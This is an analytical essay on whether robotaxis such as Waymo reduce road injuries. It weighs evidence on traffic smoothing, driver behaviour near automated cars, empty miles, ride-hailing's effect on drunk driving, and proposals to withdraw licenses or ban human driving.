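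Neither experiment counted crashes. The Nashville project aimed to reduce fuel consumption, according to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*. Hayat and colleagues expected smoother traffic to be safer, and less hard braking should give distracted drivers fewer chances to hit the car ahead. But many of the crashes prevented this way would have happened at low speed and hurt nobody. If traffic also flows faster, the remaining crashes could be more severe. To measure the effect on injuries, researchers would have to run many such cars for months and compare crashes with those on similar roads.

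Smoothing traffic waves also does little to protect people from some of the worst driving, such as drunk driving on an empty road at 2 a.m., where there are no waves to smooth. It is more relevant to a driver who looks at a phone in rush hour and looks up to find that traffic has stopped.

### How people drive near automated cars

People may also respond to automated cars by driving worse. A driver who expects a robotaxi to yield can cut in front of it, and one who trusts it to drive safely can follow it more closely.

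Several studies have found that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) describes a field test in which 18 people accepted smaller gaps and kept less distance around automated cars. An analysis of ordinary traffic also found shorter gaps behind automated cars, though the gaps varied less. In another experiment, people behaved differently only when they could see that the car was automated, which suggests they were reacting to what they believed about it.

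Following more closely gives a driver less time to stop, but following more steadily could make up for some of that. The traffic data come from the automated cars' own sensors and may give a distorted picture of the vehicles around them. According to the crash counts, people don't run into Waymo's cars more often than into other cars, which limits how much harm the way people drive behind them can be causing.

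*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to report the opposite. In the study, 63 people drove in a simulator with varying shares of automated trucks in the surrounding traffic. As that share rose from 20 to 80 percent, the proportion of their following time that people spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5 to 18.1 percent.

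The drivers had not become more careful. They kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every level, and they followed trucks 48 percent of the time in the heaviest truck traffic, compared with 8 percent in the lightest. Both totals fit drivers who follow too closely about 31 percent of the time behind cars and 5 percent behind trucks, and never change their habits:

- Few trucks: 0.92 × 31% + 0.08 × 5% ≈ 29%
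- Many trucks: 0.52 × 31% + 0.48 × 5% ≈ 19%

The size of the trucks may explain the result more than automation does. Differences between individual drivers accounted for 52 to 77 percent of the variation in the main results. The participants were mostly young people recruited through a university, and they wore virtual-reality headsets, so the exact gaps may differ on real roads. Still, the study provides no evidence that habitual tailgaters will stop tailgating because the vehicles around them are automated.

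People seem to exploit automated cars more when the cars drive more timidly. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* examines who goes first at all-way stops. When a human driver went first on a crossing path, Lyft's cars reached the crossing point 7.4 seconds later on average and Waymo's 5.3 seconds later. Human drivers left 4.7 seconds in the Lyft dataset and 4.1 seconds in the Waymo dataset. People who had been on course to arrive second went first more often against Lyft's cars than against Waymo's. The Lyft data came only from Palo Alto and the Waymo data from six cities, so local habits may explain part of the difference.

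The same study found that drivers who crossed after a Waymo needed to brake harder to avoid a possible collision than those who crossed after another human driver, with peak braking of 0.69 meters per second squared compared with 0.53. The researchers suspect that people hesitate because they can't tell what the automated car will do. Both figures are less than a tenth of the braking in an emergency stop, so the difference is a sign of confusion more than of danger.

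Some of the research they review suggests that the most aggressive drivers are the most likely to take advantage of automated cars that yield. If so, a fleet that yields very readily could make the worst driving slightly worse. Waymo's decision to make its cars more assertive may therefore have a safety benefit as well as a commercial one, provided the cars don't start to drive aggressively themselves.

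Chung and colleagues used game theory to study whether courteous driving can last under such treatment. They sorted the drivers in 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars into cooperative and uncooperative groups, based on features such as how quickly and sharply they moved over. The automated cars cooperated more often than the human drivers, both when changing lanes and when making room. Drivers faced a social dilemma in 4 percent of cases for the vehicle changing lanes and 11 percent for the vehicle behind it. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but temptation or fear may lead a driver not to.

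When the researchers simulated repeated encounters, cooperation grew regardless of the share of automated cars. They present the work mainly as a method because the dataset contains inaccuracies. The simulation also assumes that drivers shift toward whatever behavior benefits them, which is a better description of impatient drivers than of drunk or furious ones.

Some drivers are hostile rather than impatient. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports only one event in which a Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle, and that collision was simulated. The other driver had cut in and immediately braked, which Waymo considered consistent with an "antagonistic motive". Leaving more room helps against such drivers, but it also gives them space to cut in again.

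### What a bystander gains when few cars are automated

Suppose automated cars replace 3 percent of all driving, chosen at random, and add no traffic. If they injure pedestrians 93 percent less often than human drivers do, as Waymo's figures suggest, the number of pedestrians injured by cars falls by about 2.8 percent (0.03 × 0.93). The other 97 percent of driving is as dangerous as before. A robotaxi may avoid a driver who runs a red light, but that driver can still hit a cyclist at the next intersection.

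People in human-driven cars gain about as little. If the automated cars, which do only 3 percent of the driving, avoided every two-car crash, those crashes would fall by almost 6 percent (1 − 0.97² = 0.059). But half of the cars spared a crash would be automated, so everyone else's risk of a two-car crash would fall by only 3 percent. A robotaxi passenger is protected from the remaining bad drivers on every trip, while other people are protected only when the vehicle they meet is automated.

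Traffic smoothing is the only effect of automated cars that could extend well beyond their share of traffic. Temple University says a single car could influence up to 20 others. If the automated cars were evenly spaced and each influenced 20 others, 3 percent of the traffic could steady about 60 percent of the rest. That would happen only in heavy traffic, with cars programmed to smooth it. The experiments took place on a closed track and a freeway, so they did not test whether smoothing protects pedestrians.

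## Whether the worst drivers would be the ones to stop driving

A small automated fleet can do little about the bad drivers around it, so much depends on whose driving it replaces. The three risk groups from the 100-Car Study give a rough idea of how much. Suppose everyone drives the same distance, with 6 percent of drivers in the high-risk group, 12 percent in the moderate group and 82 percent in the low-risk group. The average rate of crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles is then

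0.06 × 3.95 + 0.12 × 1.75 + 0.82 × 0.39 ≈ 0.77

If automated cars have the low-risk group's rate, replacing the riskiest 6 percent of drivers lowers the average rate by 0.06 × (3.95 − 0.39) ≈ 0.21, or 28 percent. Replacing a random 6 percent lowers it by 0.06 × (0.77 − 0.39) ≈ 0.023, or 3 percent.

The next table varies the automated car's rate and adds miles, such as those driven empty between passengers. The "82% below average" rows use Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, which may not hold for near-crashes.

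| Automated car's rate | Extra miles per mile replaced | Riskiest 6% replaced | Random 6% replaced | Only low-risk drivers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the average driver | 0 | −25% | 0% | +3% |
| Same as a low-risk driver | 0 | −28% | −3% | 0% |
| 82% below average | 0 | −30% | −5% | −2% |
| Same as a low-risk driver | 1 | −25% | 0% | +3% |
| 82% below average | 1 | −29% | −4% | −1% |

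Whose driving is replaced matters far more than anything else in the table. Even a mediocre automated car does a lot of good if it replaces the worst drivers. If it replaces ordinary drivers, whether it does any good depends on its crash rate and how many miles it drives empty. To match the benefit of replacing the riskiest 6 percent, a car as safe as a low-risk driver would have to take over 57 percent of all driving, chosen at random, and a car 82 percent safer than average would have to take over 36 percent.

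But no service will attract exactly the riskiest drivers. If cars with the low-risk rate take over 6 percent of all driving, and high-risk drivers are twice as likely as everyone else to switch, events fall by 4.4 percent. If high-risk drivers are half as likely as everyone else to switch, events fall by 2.2 percent. So a moderate tendency either way leaves the reduction much closer to 3 percent than to 28. The 28 percent figure is also probably too high, because luck exaggerates the differences between the study's groups.

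### Who rides in robotaxis

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 U.S. adults, 5 percent had ridden in a driverless car and 71 percent said they would not be comfortable in one (Pew Research Center, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026).

Early robotaxi passengers seem to be people who were already used to being driven. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses emailed receipts from Uber customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The 268 customers who started using Waymo in late 2025 had averaged 18.6 Uber trips in the first half of that year, 72 percent more than customers who never tried Waymo.

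The receipts don't show that the Waymo users swapped Uber rides for Waymo rides. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by about as much among the Waymo users (13.8 percent) as among the others (13.2 percent). The Waymo users' total rides, including Lyft, rose from 22.8 to 25.3, while the others' total fell from 12.9 to 11.4. Waymo may therefore have replaced other kinds of travel, or led people to take trips they would not otherwise have taken. But the Waymo users are a small, self-selected group and may simply have been going out more. The receipts also can't show how many of the additional rides replaced a drive in the passenger's own car.

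Surveys of human-driven ride-hailing do ask what each trip replaced. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, surveyed Uber and Lyft users in four metropolitan areas in 2018 and 2019. According to Streetsblog's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024), 47 percent of the trips replaced transit, carpooling, walking or cycling, and almost 6 percent would not have happened otherwise. At most about 47 percent, then, replaced driving alone or taking an ordinary taxi.

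Robotaxis may also replace trips that people could make without driving. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyzes nearly 14 million Waymo trips in California from August 2023 to December 2025. The average trip works out to about 3.4 miles with a passenger, short enough in many cases for a bus or a bicycle. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* finds more trips in walkable neighborhoods with many jobs and a mix of land uses, where people have the most alternatives to driving.

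The evidence on time of day is more encouraging. People do only 1.5 percent of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., but the share of Waymo's miles driven in those hours is about four times as large, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). In the four areas that Scanlon and colleagues studied, human crash rates during those hours were 2 to 5 times the overall average on weekdays and about 3 to 6 times on weekends. Over 127 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than people driving in the same places at the same hours would have had, and 189 of that reduction came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

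These figures address one objection to Waymo's record, that its usual benchmark ignores the time of day. They don't show that Waymo prevented 189 crashes by keeping drunk or tired drivers off the road. The time-adjusted benchmark assumes that each robotaxi replaced a typical driver at that hour, and typical drivers at 2 a.m. include many drunk ones. But a passenger leaving a bar might otherwise have called an Uber with a sober driver, so the robotaxi may not have kept a drunk driver off the road.

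### Robotaxis compared with ride-hail drivers

If a robotaxi replaces an Uber, the relevant comparison is with the Uber driver. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared robotaxis with Uber drivers on San Francisco's streets, excluding freeways.

| Fleet | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
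| Waymo, unpaid driverless rides | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, unpaid driverless rides | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, paid driverless rides | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

Waymo's and Uber's crash rates look almost equal, but Waymo's 14 crashes are too few to tell. Its true rate could have been from about 8 to 24 per million miles. The comparison is also unfair to the robotaxis, which had to report every contact, while Uber drivers may not report every crash to the company. But the robotaxis did more of their driving at night, when streets are emptier.

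Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives 64.9 crashes per million miles for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, based on 5.6 million miles of recorded driving from 2016 to 2018. That is more than four times the Uber rate. Against this benchmark, Cruise's driverless cars would look slightly better than human drivers instead of about four times worse. Some of the difference is real, because recording equipment detects bumps that drivers never report. But Chen and Shladover argue that the calculation may have counted some crashes twice by combining two overlapping sets of cars, and that it applied a higher crash rate to the whole city than the best-supported one.

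Injury crashes are a better basis for comparison, because drivers are less likely to leave them unreported. Someone alleged an injury in 24 percent of the Uber crashes, which works out to 3.7 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 82 percent lower. The Uber mileage adds up the lengths of passengers' trips, so it may leave out driving between passengers. If those miles made up 40 percent of the total, the Uber rate would fall to 2.2, and Waymo's would still be 70 percent lower. The comparison is rough because the Uber figures come from 2020, when the pandemic changed traffic, and the Waymo figures are recent.

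A July 2026 report compared Waymo unfavorably with New York City's for-hire drivers, but its researchers retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's crash data (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). The report is therefore no longer evidence either way.

Replacing a ride-hail driver with a Waymo probably prevents injuries, but it does less to take the worst drivers off the road. Ride-hail drivers are younger and more often male than drivers in general, and some are tired from working long hours. However, few are likely to be drunk at work, and they aren't the drivers that the argument for automated driving is about.

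### Empty and added miles

California's Waymos had a passenger aboard for about 54 percent of their miles. The share rose from 36 percent in the first month of paid service but has stayed between 55 and 57 percent since mid-2025. Human ride-hail drivers don't do much better, with more than 40 percent of their miles empty, according to an estimate Abdelhalim cites.

How much more robotaxis drive empty than ride-hail cars depends on parking. According to Streetsblog's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo Traffic* (2026), the New York report estimates that robotaxis' rate of empty driving is 14.8 percent higher than that of the city's ride-hail cars. (The retraction covers only the report's safety analysis.) California's robotaxis spend about 58 percent of their waiting time parked. If that share fell to 33 percent, as might happen in a crowded city, their empty miles would rise by 37 percent, according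 to Open Plans' *NEW STUDY*. A city could prevent some of this driving by giving the cars somewhere to park.

Waymo's claimed benefit depends heavily on how far its cars drive empty and how many bus trips they replace. At the California rate of empty running, robotaxis drive about 1.87 million miles to provide a million passenger miles. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that driving produces 1.25 injury crashes. People driving themselves the same million miles would have 3.77, by Waymo's benchmark. Robotaxis therefore reduce injury crashes only if at least a third of their passenger miles replace human driving (1.25 ÷ 3.77).

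If the Davis survey is a guide, robotaxis pass this test, but by a smaller margin than the headline figures suggest. Suppose 47 percent of Waymo's passenger miles replaced human driving and the rest replaced travel that added no cars to the road.

| What the 47% would otherwise have been | Injury crashes prevented over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|
| Passengers driving themselves | About 75 |
| Ride-hail trips with 40% empty miles | About 250 |
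| Waymo's comparison, which matches every mile with a human mile | 841 |

Waymo's figure is a fair measure of whether its cars crash less than people do over the same distance, but not of how many injury crashes the service has prevented in the cities where it operates. The two smaller figures are crude because they apply a survey of other companies' customers to Waymo and treat trips as if they were miles. They also assume the replaced drivers were average. If many of Waymo's late-night passengers would otherwise have driven drunk, the true benefit could be much larger.

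### Ride-hailing as a precedent

Uber and Lyft have offered drunk people a ride home for more than a decade, so their effect on drunk driving is the best available guide to what robotaxis might do. Researchers disagree about what that effect has been.

Uber cites two favorable studies. It says that alcohol-related crash deaths in Houston fell by 24 percent after it launched there, and that its presence nationally was associated with 5.2 percent fewer traffic deaths, or more than 600 lives saved in a year. The two national figures are inconsistent, because 5.2 percent of all US road deaths would be nearly 2,000. Six hundred is about 5 percent of the deaths in alcohol-related crashes, so the claim may refer only to those.

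Noli Brazil and David Kirk found in a 2016 study that Uber's arrival was not associated with a change in total traffic deaths, drunk-driving deaths, or deaths on weekends and holidays. The study covered the 100 most populous US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2014 and used the different dates on which Uber arrived in each.

In *The Cost of Convenience*, John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Livia Yi reached the opposite conclusion from Uber, linking the arrival of ride-hailing to more traffic deaths. They estimated the annual cost in lives at $5.33 billion to $13.24 billion, or roughly 530 to 1,320 deaths if each life is valued at $10 million. They also found more miles driven on main roads, more congestion and more new car registrations. These increases were larger in cities where more people had used transit or carpools, which suggests that ride-hailing moved people out of buses and shared cars.

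These studies conflict partly because most of them account only for whether Uber is present in a city. In *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson and Davis (2021) show that this is a poor measure of how much people use it. They obtained Uber's monthly records for each census tract, an area about the size of a neighborhood. Their paper is apparently the national study that Uber cites.

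How a study measures ride-hailing can affect whether it detects a drop in deaths. Suppose a city has 50 alcohol-related deaths a year, ten of them in neighborhoods where people use ride-hailing heavily. If ride-hailing prevents a fifth of those ten, the city's total falls from 50 to 48. Chance can easily move the total by seven in either direction, so a researcher who knew only the year Uber arrived would probably not detect the drop. A researcher with neighborhood records from many cities could compare places with heavy and light use, and would have a better chance of detecting it.

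The studies also measure different things. Alcohol-related crashes account for about 30 percent of road deaths. If ride-hailing cut those deaths by 6 percent but extra traffic raised all other deaths by 4 percent, total deaths would rise by 1 percent (0.3 × −6 + 0.7 × 4). Uber's claim that it reduced drunk driving and its critics' claim that it increased road deaths would then both be true.

Local alternatives to driving probably matter too. *Associating Ridesourcing with Road Safety Outcomes* (2020), a study of Austin, suggests that ride-hailing should reduce drunk-driving offenses most where other ways home are missing or less attractive than driving drunk. In some cities, drunk people can already take a late-night train home, so ride-hailing there may mostly take passengers from the train.

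The evidence leans toward ride-hailing modestly reducing drunk-driving deaths, since Anderson and Davis had the best measure of its use. The evidence is weaker on whether deaths from the extra traffic cancel that reduction. Extra traffic should be less of a problem with robotaxis than with ride-hailing, because a Waymo mile is much safer than a human-driven one.

Uber has been available in large American cities for years, yet drunk driving is still common. Many urban drunk drivers could have ordered a ride and chose not to. A robotaxi offers them much the same choice, so it will change their minds only if it is cheaper, quicker to arrive or more pleasant than an Uber. Some may well prefer it because they dislike riding with a stranger while drunk.

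### Evidence on robotaxis and drunk driving

No published study appears to have tested whether drunk driving falls when robotaxis arrive. Waymo, with AAA and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, offered a $5 discount on 2,500 rides during the 2026 soccer World Cup (AAA, 2026). Researchers could learn from discounts like this if a company gave them to randomly chosen customers and compared how customers with and without the discount got home.

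Deaths would be a poor measure of Waymo's effect on drunk driving at the current scale. The United States has about 127 million drunk-driving trips and 12,000 alcohol-related deaths a year, or roughly one death for every 11,000 drunk trips. If one in 200 of Waymo's 14 million California trips replaced a drunk drive, there would be 70,000 fewer drunk trips and about six or seven fewer deaths, spread over 29 months and several cities. That change would be too small to detect in the death counts. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting an effect in late-night injury crashes or drunk-driving arrests, although arrests also depend on how many police officers are looking for drunk drivers.

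By the same calculation, each replaced trip would be very valuable. These trips would make up only half a percent of the service's rides but would prevent six or seven deaths.

### Drivers whom robotaxis may not reach

A person who drives to a bar has already paid for the car and insurance, so driving home seems almost free. A taxi costs a fare and leaves the car at the bar, so the person may have to pay again to fetch it the next day. Robotaxis are therefore more likely to prevent drunk driving if people also use them to go out. In a Los Angeles survey reported by LAist, 91 percent of respondents traveled in private vehicles as drivers or passengers, far more than used any other form of transport.

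An automated car that the drinker owns would solve this problem, because it would be parked outside the bar and riding home in it would be easier than driving. But the car would have to do all of the driving, and today's driverless services are taxis.

Private ownership of automated cars would also spread slowly. If owners replaced one car in twenty each year and every new car drove itself, about half of the cars on the road would be automated after ten years. People who can't afford a new car would be among the last to own an automated one. A robotaxi passenger, by contrast, gets a new, well-maintained car for the price of a ride. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) notes that moving trips to newer cars could improve safety even if people were still driving them.

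But robotaxis are still very rare. The United States has 285 million registered vehicles, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Waymo's driverless fleet had 4,488 cars at the time of its November 2026 recalls, or about one for every 63,500 registered vehicles. A taxi business also needs customers close together. In a rural county, a car might have to drive ten empty miles to collect someone for a five-mile trip, which raises both the price and the wait. Drunk people there often can't get an ordinary taxi either, so a ride home might change the most behavior in these areas, but companies have the least reason to offer one there.

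People who enjoy driving fast would lose that enjoyment in a robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit, and a lower fare won't change that. Unless their preferences change, automated cars will replace fewer of their miles than of other people's.

These obstacles suggest that voluntary adoption will reduce fatigued driving and occasional drunk driving more than deliberate recklessness. Robotaxis may keep some bad drivers off the road when and where they would be dangerous, but nothing in the evidence suggests that these will mainly be the worst drivers.

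### Withdrawing licenses

Governments could instead require dangerous drivers to stop driving. Courts are reluctant to do this now because losing a license can mean losing a job, and in many places it means being unable to shop or see a doctor without help. The same worry makes it hard for families and doctors to tell an older person with failing eyesight to stop driving. Cheap automated travel would reduce this hardship. Courts could then ban people from driving while leaving them able to travel, and could reasonably do so after fewer offenses.

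The argument depends on robotaxis being available where the offender lives. A judge could tell an offender in central Phoenix to take a robotaxi to work, but not one in a remote part of Arizona. If courts applied the same standard in both places, the rural offender would face a much heavier penalty for the same offense.

Withdrawing a license also doesn't stop someone from driving. In the worked example, if the riskiest 6 percent lost their licenses and three-quarters of them drove anyway, as people without a license tend to do now, crashes and near-crashes would fall by 7 percent instead of 28. Automated travel might reduce illegal driving among people who have to get to work, but it would do little about those who drive because they want to. For them, a court would still need an interlock, a speed limiter or the power to take the car.

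Identifying dangerous drivers is harder than punishing them, because most drunk drivers in fatal crashes have no recent drunk-driving conviction. Insurers and carmakers could identify more risky drivers from recordings of hard braking and close calls, but then people might lose their licenses because a model predicted they would crash. Some of them would be safe drivers with difficult routes. A cheap alternative to driving would make these mistakes less harmful, which strengthens the case for acting on predictions. The mistakes would still be unfair, though, and drivers would need a way to see and challenge the evidence.

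### Banning human driving

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017 that driving should be illegal once driverless vehicles pose less risk to other people than human drivers do. They wrote that human drivers would then be the moral equivalent of "drunk robots." They also argued that it would be unethical to sell driverless vehicles before that point.

Sparrow and Howard argue that drunk driving is banned because it exposes other people to a risk the driver could easily have avoided. Sober driving is also dangerous, but people accept it because they need to travel and have no safer way to drive. If driverless cars become a safer option, anyone who still insists on driving will also be exposing others to an avoidable risk. A regulator who found that one model of driverless car crashed several times as often as another would probably take it off the road, and Sparrow and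 Howard see no good reason to be more lenient when the worse driver is human.

How much a ban would add depends on how well automated cars drive. The next table is based on the worked example and the assumption that everyone who has to stop driving travels the same distance by automated car.

| Who has to stop driving | Reduction if the cars match a low-risk driver | Reduction if the cars are 82% safer than average |
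|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 6% | 28% | 30% |
| Riskiest 18% | 49% | 55% |
| Everyone | 49% | 82% |

If automated cars are only as safe as low-risk drivers, banning those drivers from driving has no safety benefit. If the cars are as safe as Waymo's record suggests, about a third of the benefit comes from replacing people who already drive well. Sparrow and Howard's argument therefore applies to careful drivers only if the cars are safer than they are, not just safer than the average driver.

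Even then, each careful driver adds little danger. A sober, attentive driver has, by a rough estimate, 2.71 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 1.28 for Waymo. At those rates, a careful driver who covers 10,000 miles a year adds about one crash every 70 years by not switching. One of the worst drivers in the hypothetical mixed town adds one every five years. The strongest argument from liberty against a ban relies on the careful driver's risk being so small. Many people enjoy driving or value being able to go where they like without asking a company, and societies let people impose small risks on each other for things they value. The argument is much weaker for dangerous drivers, because nobody has a good claim to impose a large and avoidable risk on a stranger. A defender of the ban can correctly answer that small risks add up when 200 million people impose them, but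 the same reasoning would justify banning many other ordinary pleasures.

The cost of a ban would fall mostly on people whose cars it made useless. Someone with a paid-off ten-year-old car, who may travel cheaply today, would have to buy a much newer car or pay for every trip. A government could phase the ban in as old cars wear out, or pay owners to give them up. It could also spend the same money on transit or safer streets, so the ban should be compared with those alternatives by how many lives each would save.

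Another objection is privacy, because a robotaxi company knows where each customer goes and when, and its cars carry cameras. People who dislike this can currently drive themselves. Under a ban on human driving, only people who owned a car that kept its data private could travel by car without leaving a record. Legislators could limit what companies store and whom they share it with, but people would have to trust that the limits worked. Depending on a few companies would also make faults more disruptive. When Waymo suspended service in four cities because of flooding, residents could still drive themselves.

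The hardest objection to a ban may be that some people would lose access to travel. In San Francisco, demand for robotaxis is lower in disadvantaged neighborhoods, according to *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco*. Price, trust and local service could each explain that. Under a ban, neighborhoods that use robotaxis less would also be less able to travel. Public subsidies might help, and they have a small precedent in the Phoenix area, where a transit agency tried Waymo rides for its paratransit users (Stopher, Magassy and colleagues, 2021, *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand*). A nationwide ban would need something similar for everyone who could not afford the fare, including people in places that no robotaxi company serves.

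A government could respond to most of these objections by restricting human driving gradually. It might start with repeat offenders, then raise the standard for getting and keeping a license where automated travel is cheap and reliable, and leave careful drivers alone. According to the table's figures, restricting the riskiest 18 percent of drivers would achieve about two-thirds of the benefit of a complete ban, even with automated cars as safe as Waymo's. That assumes the government can identify those drivers and that they obey, but license withdrawal fails on those points today. A complete ban would be easier to enforce in one respect, because police would know that anyone they saw driving was breaking the law.
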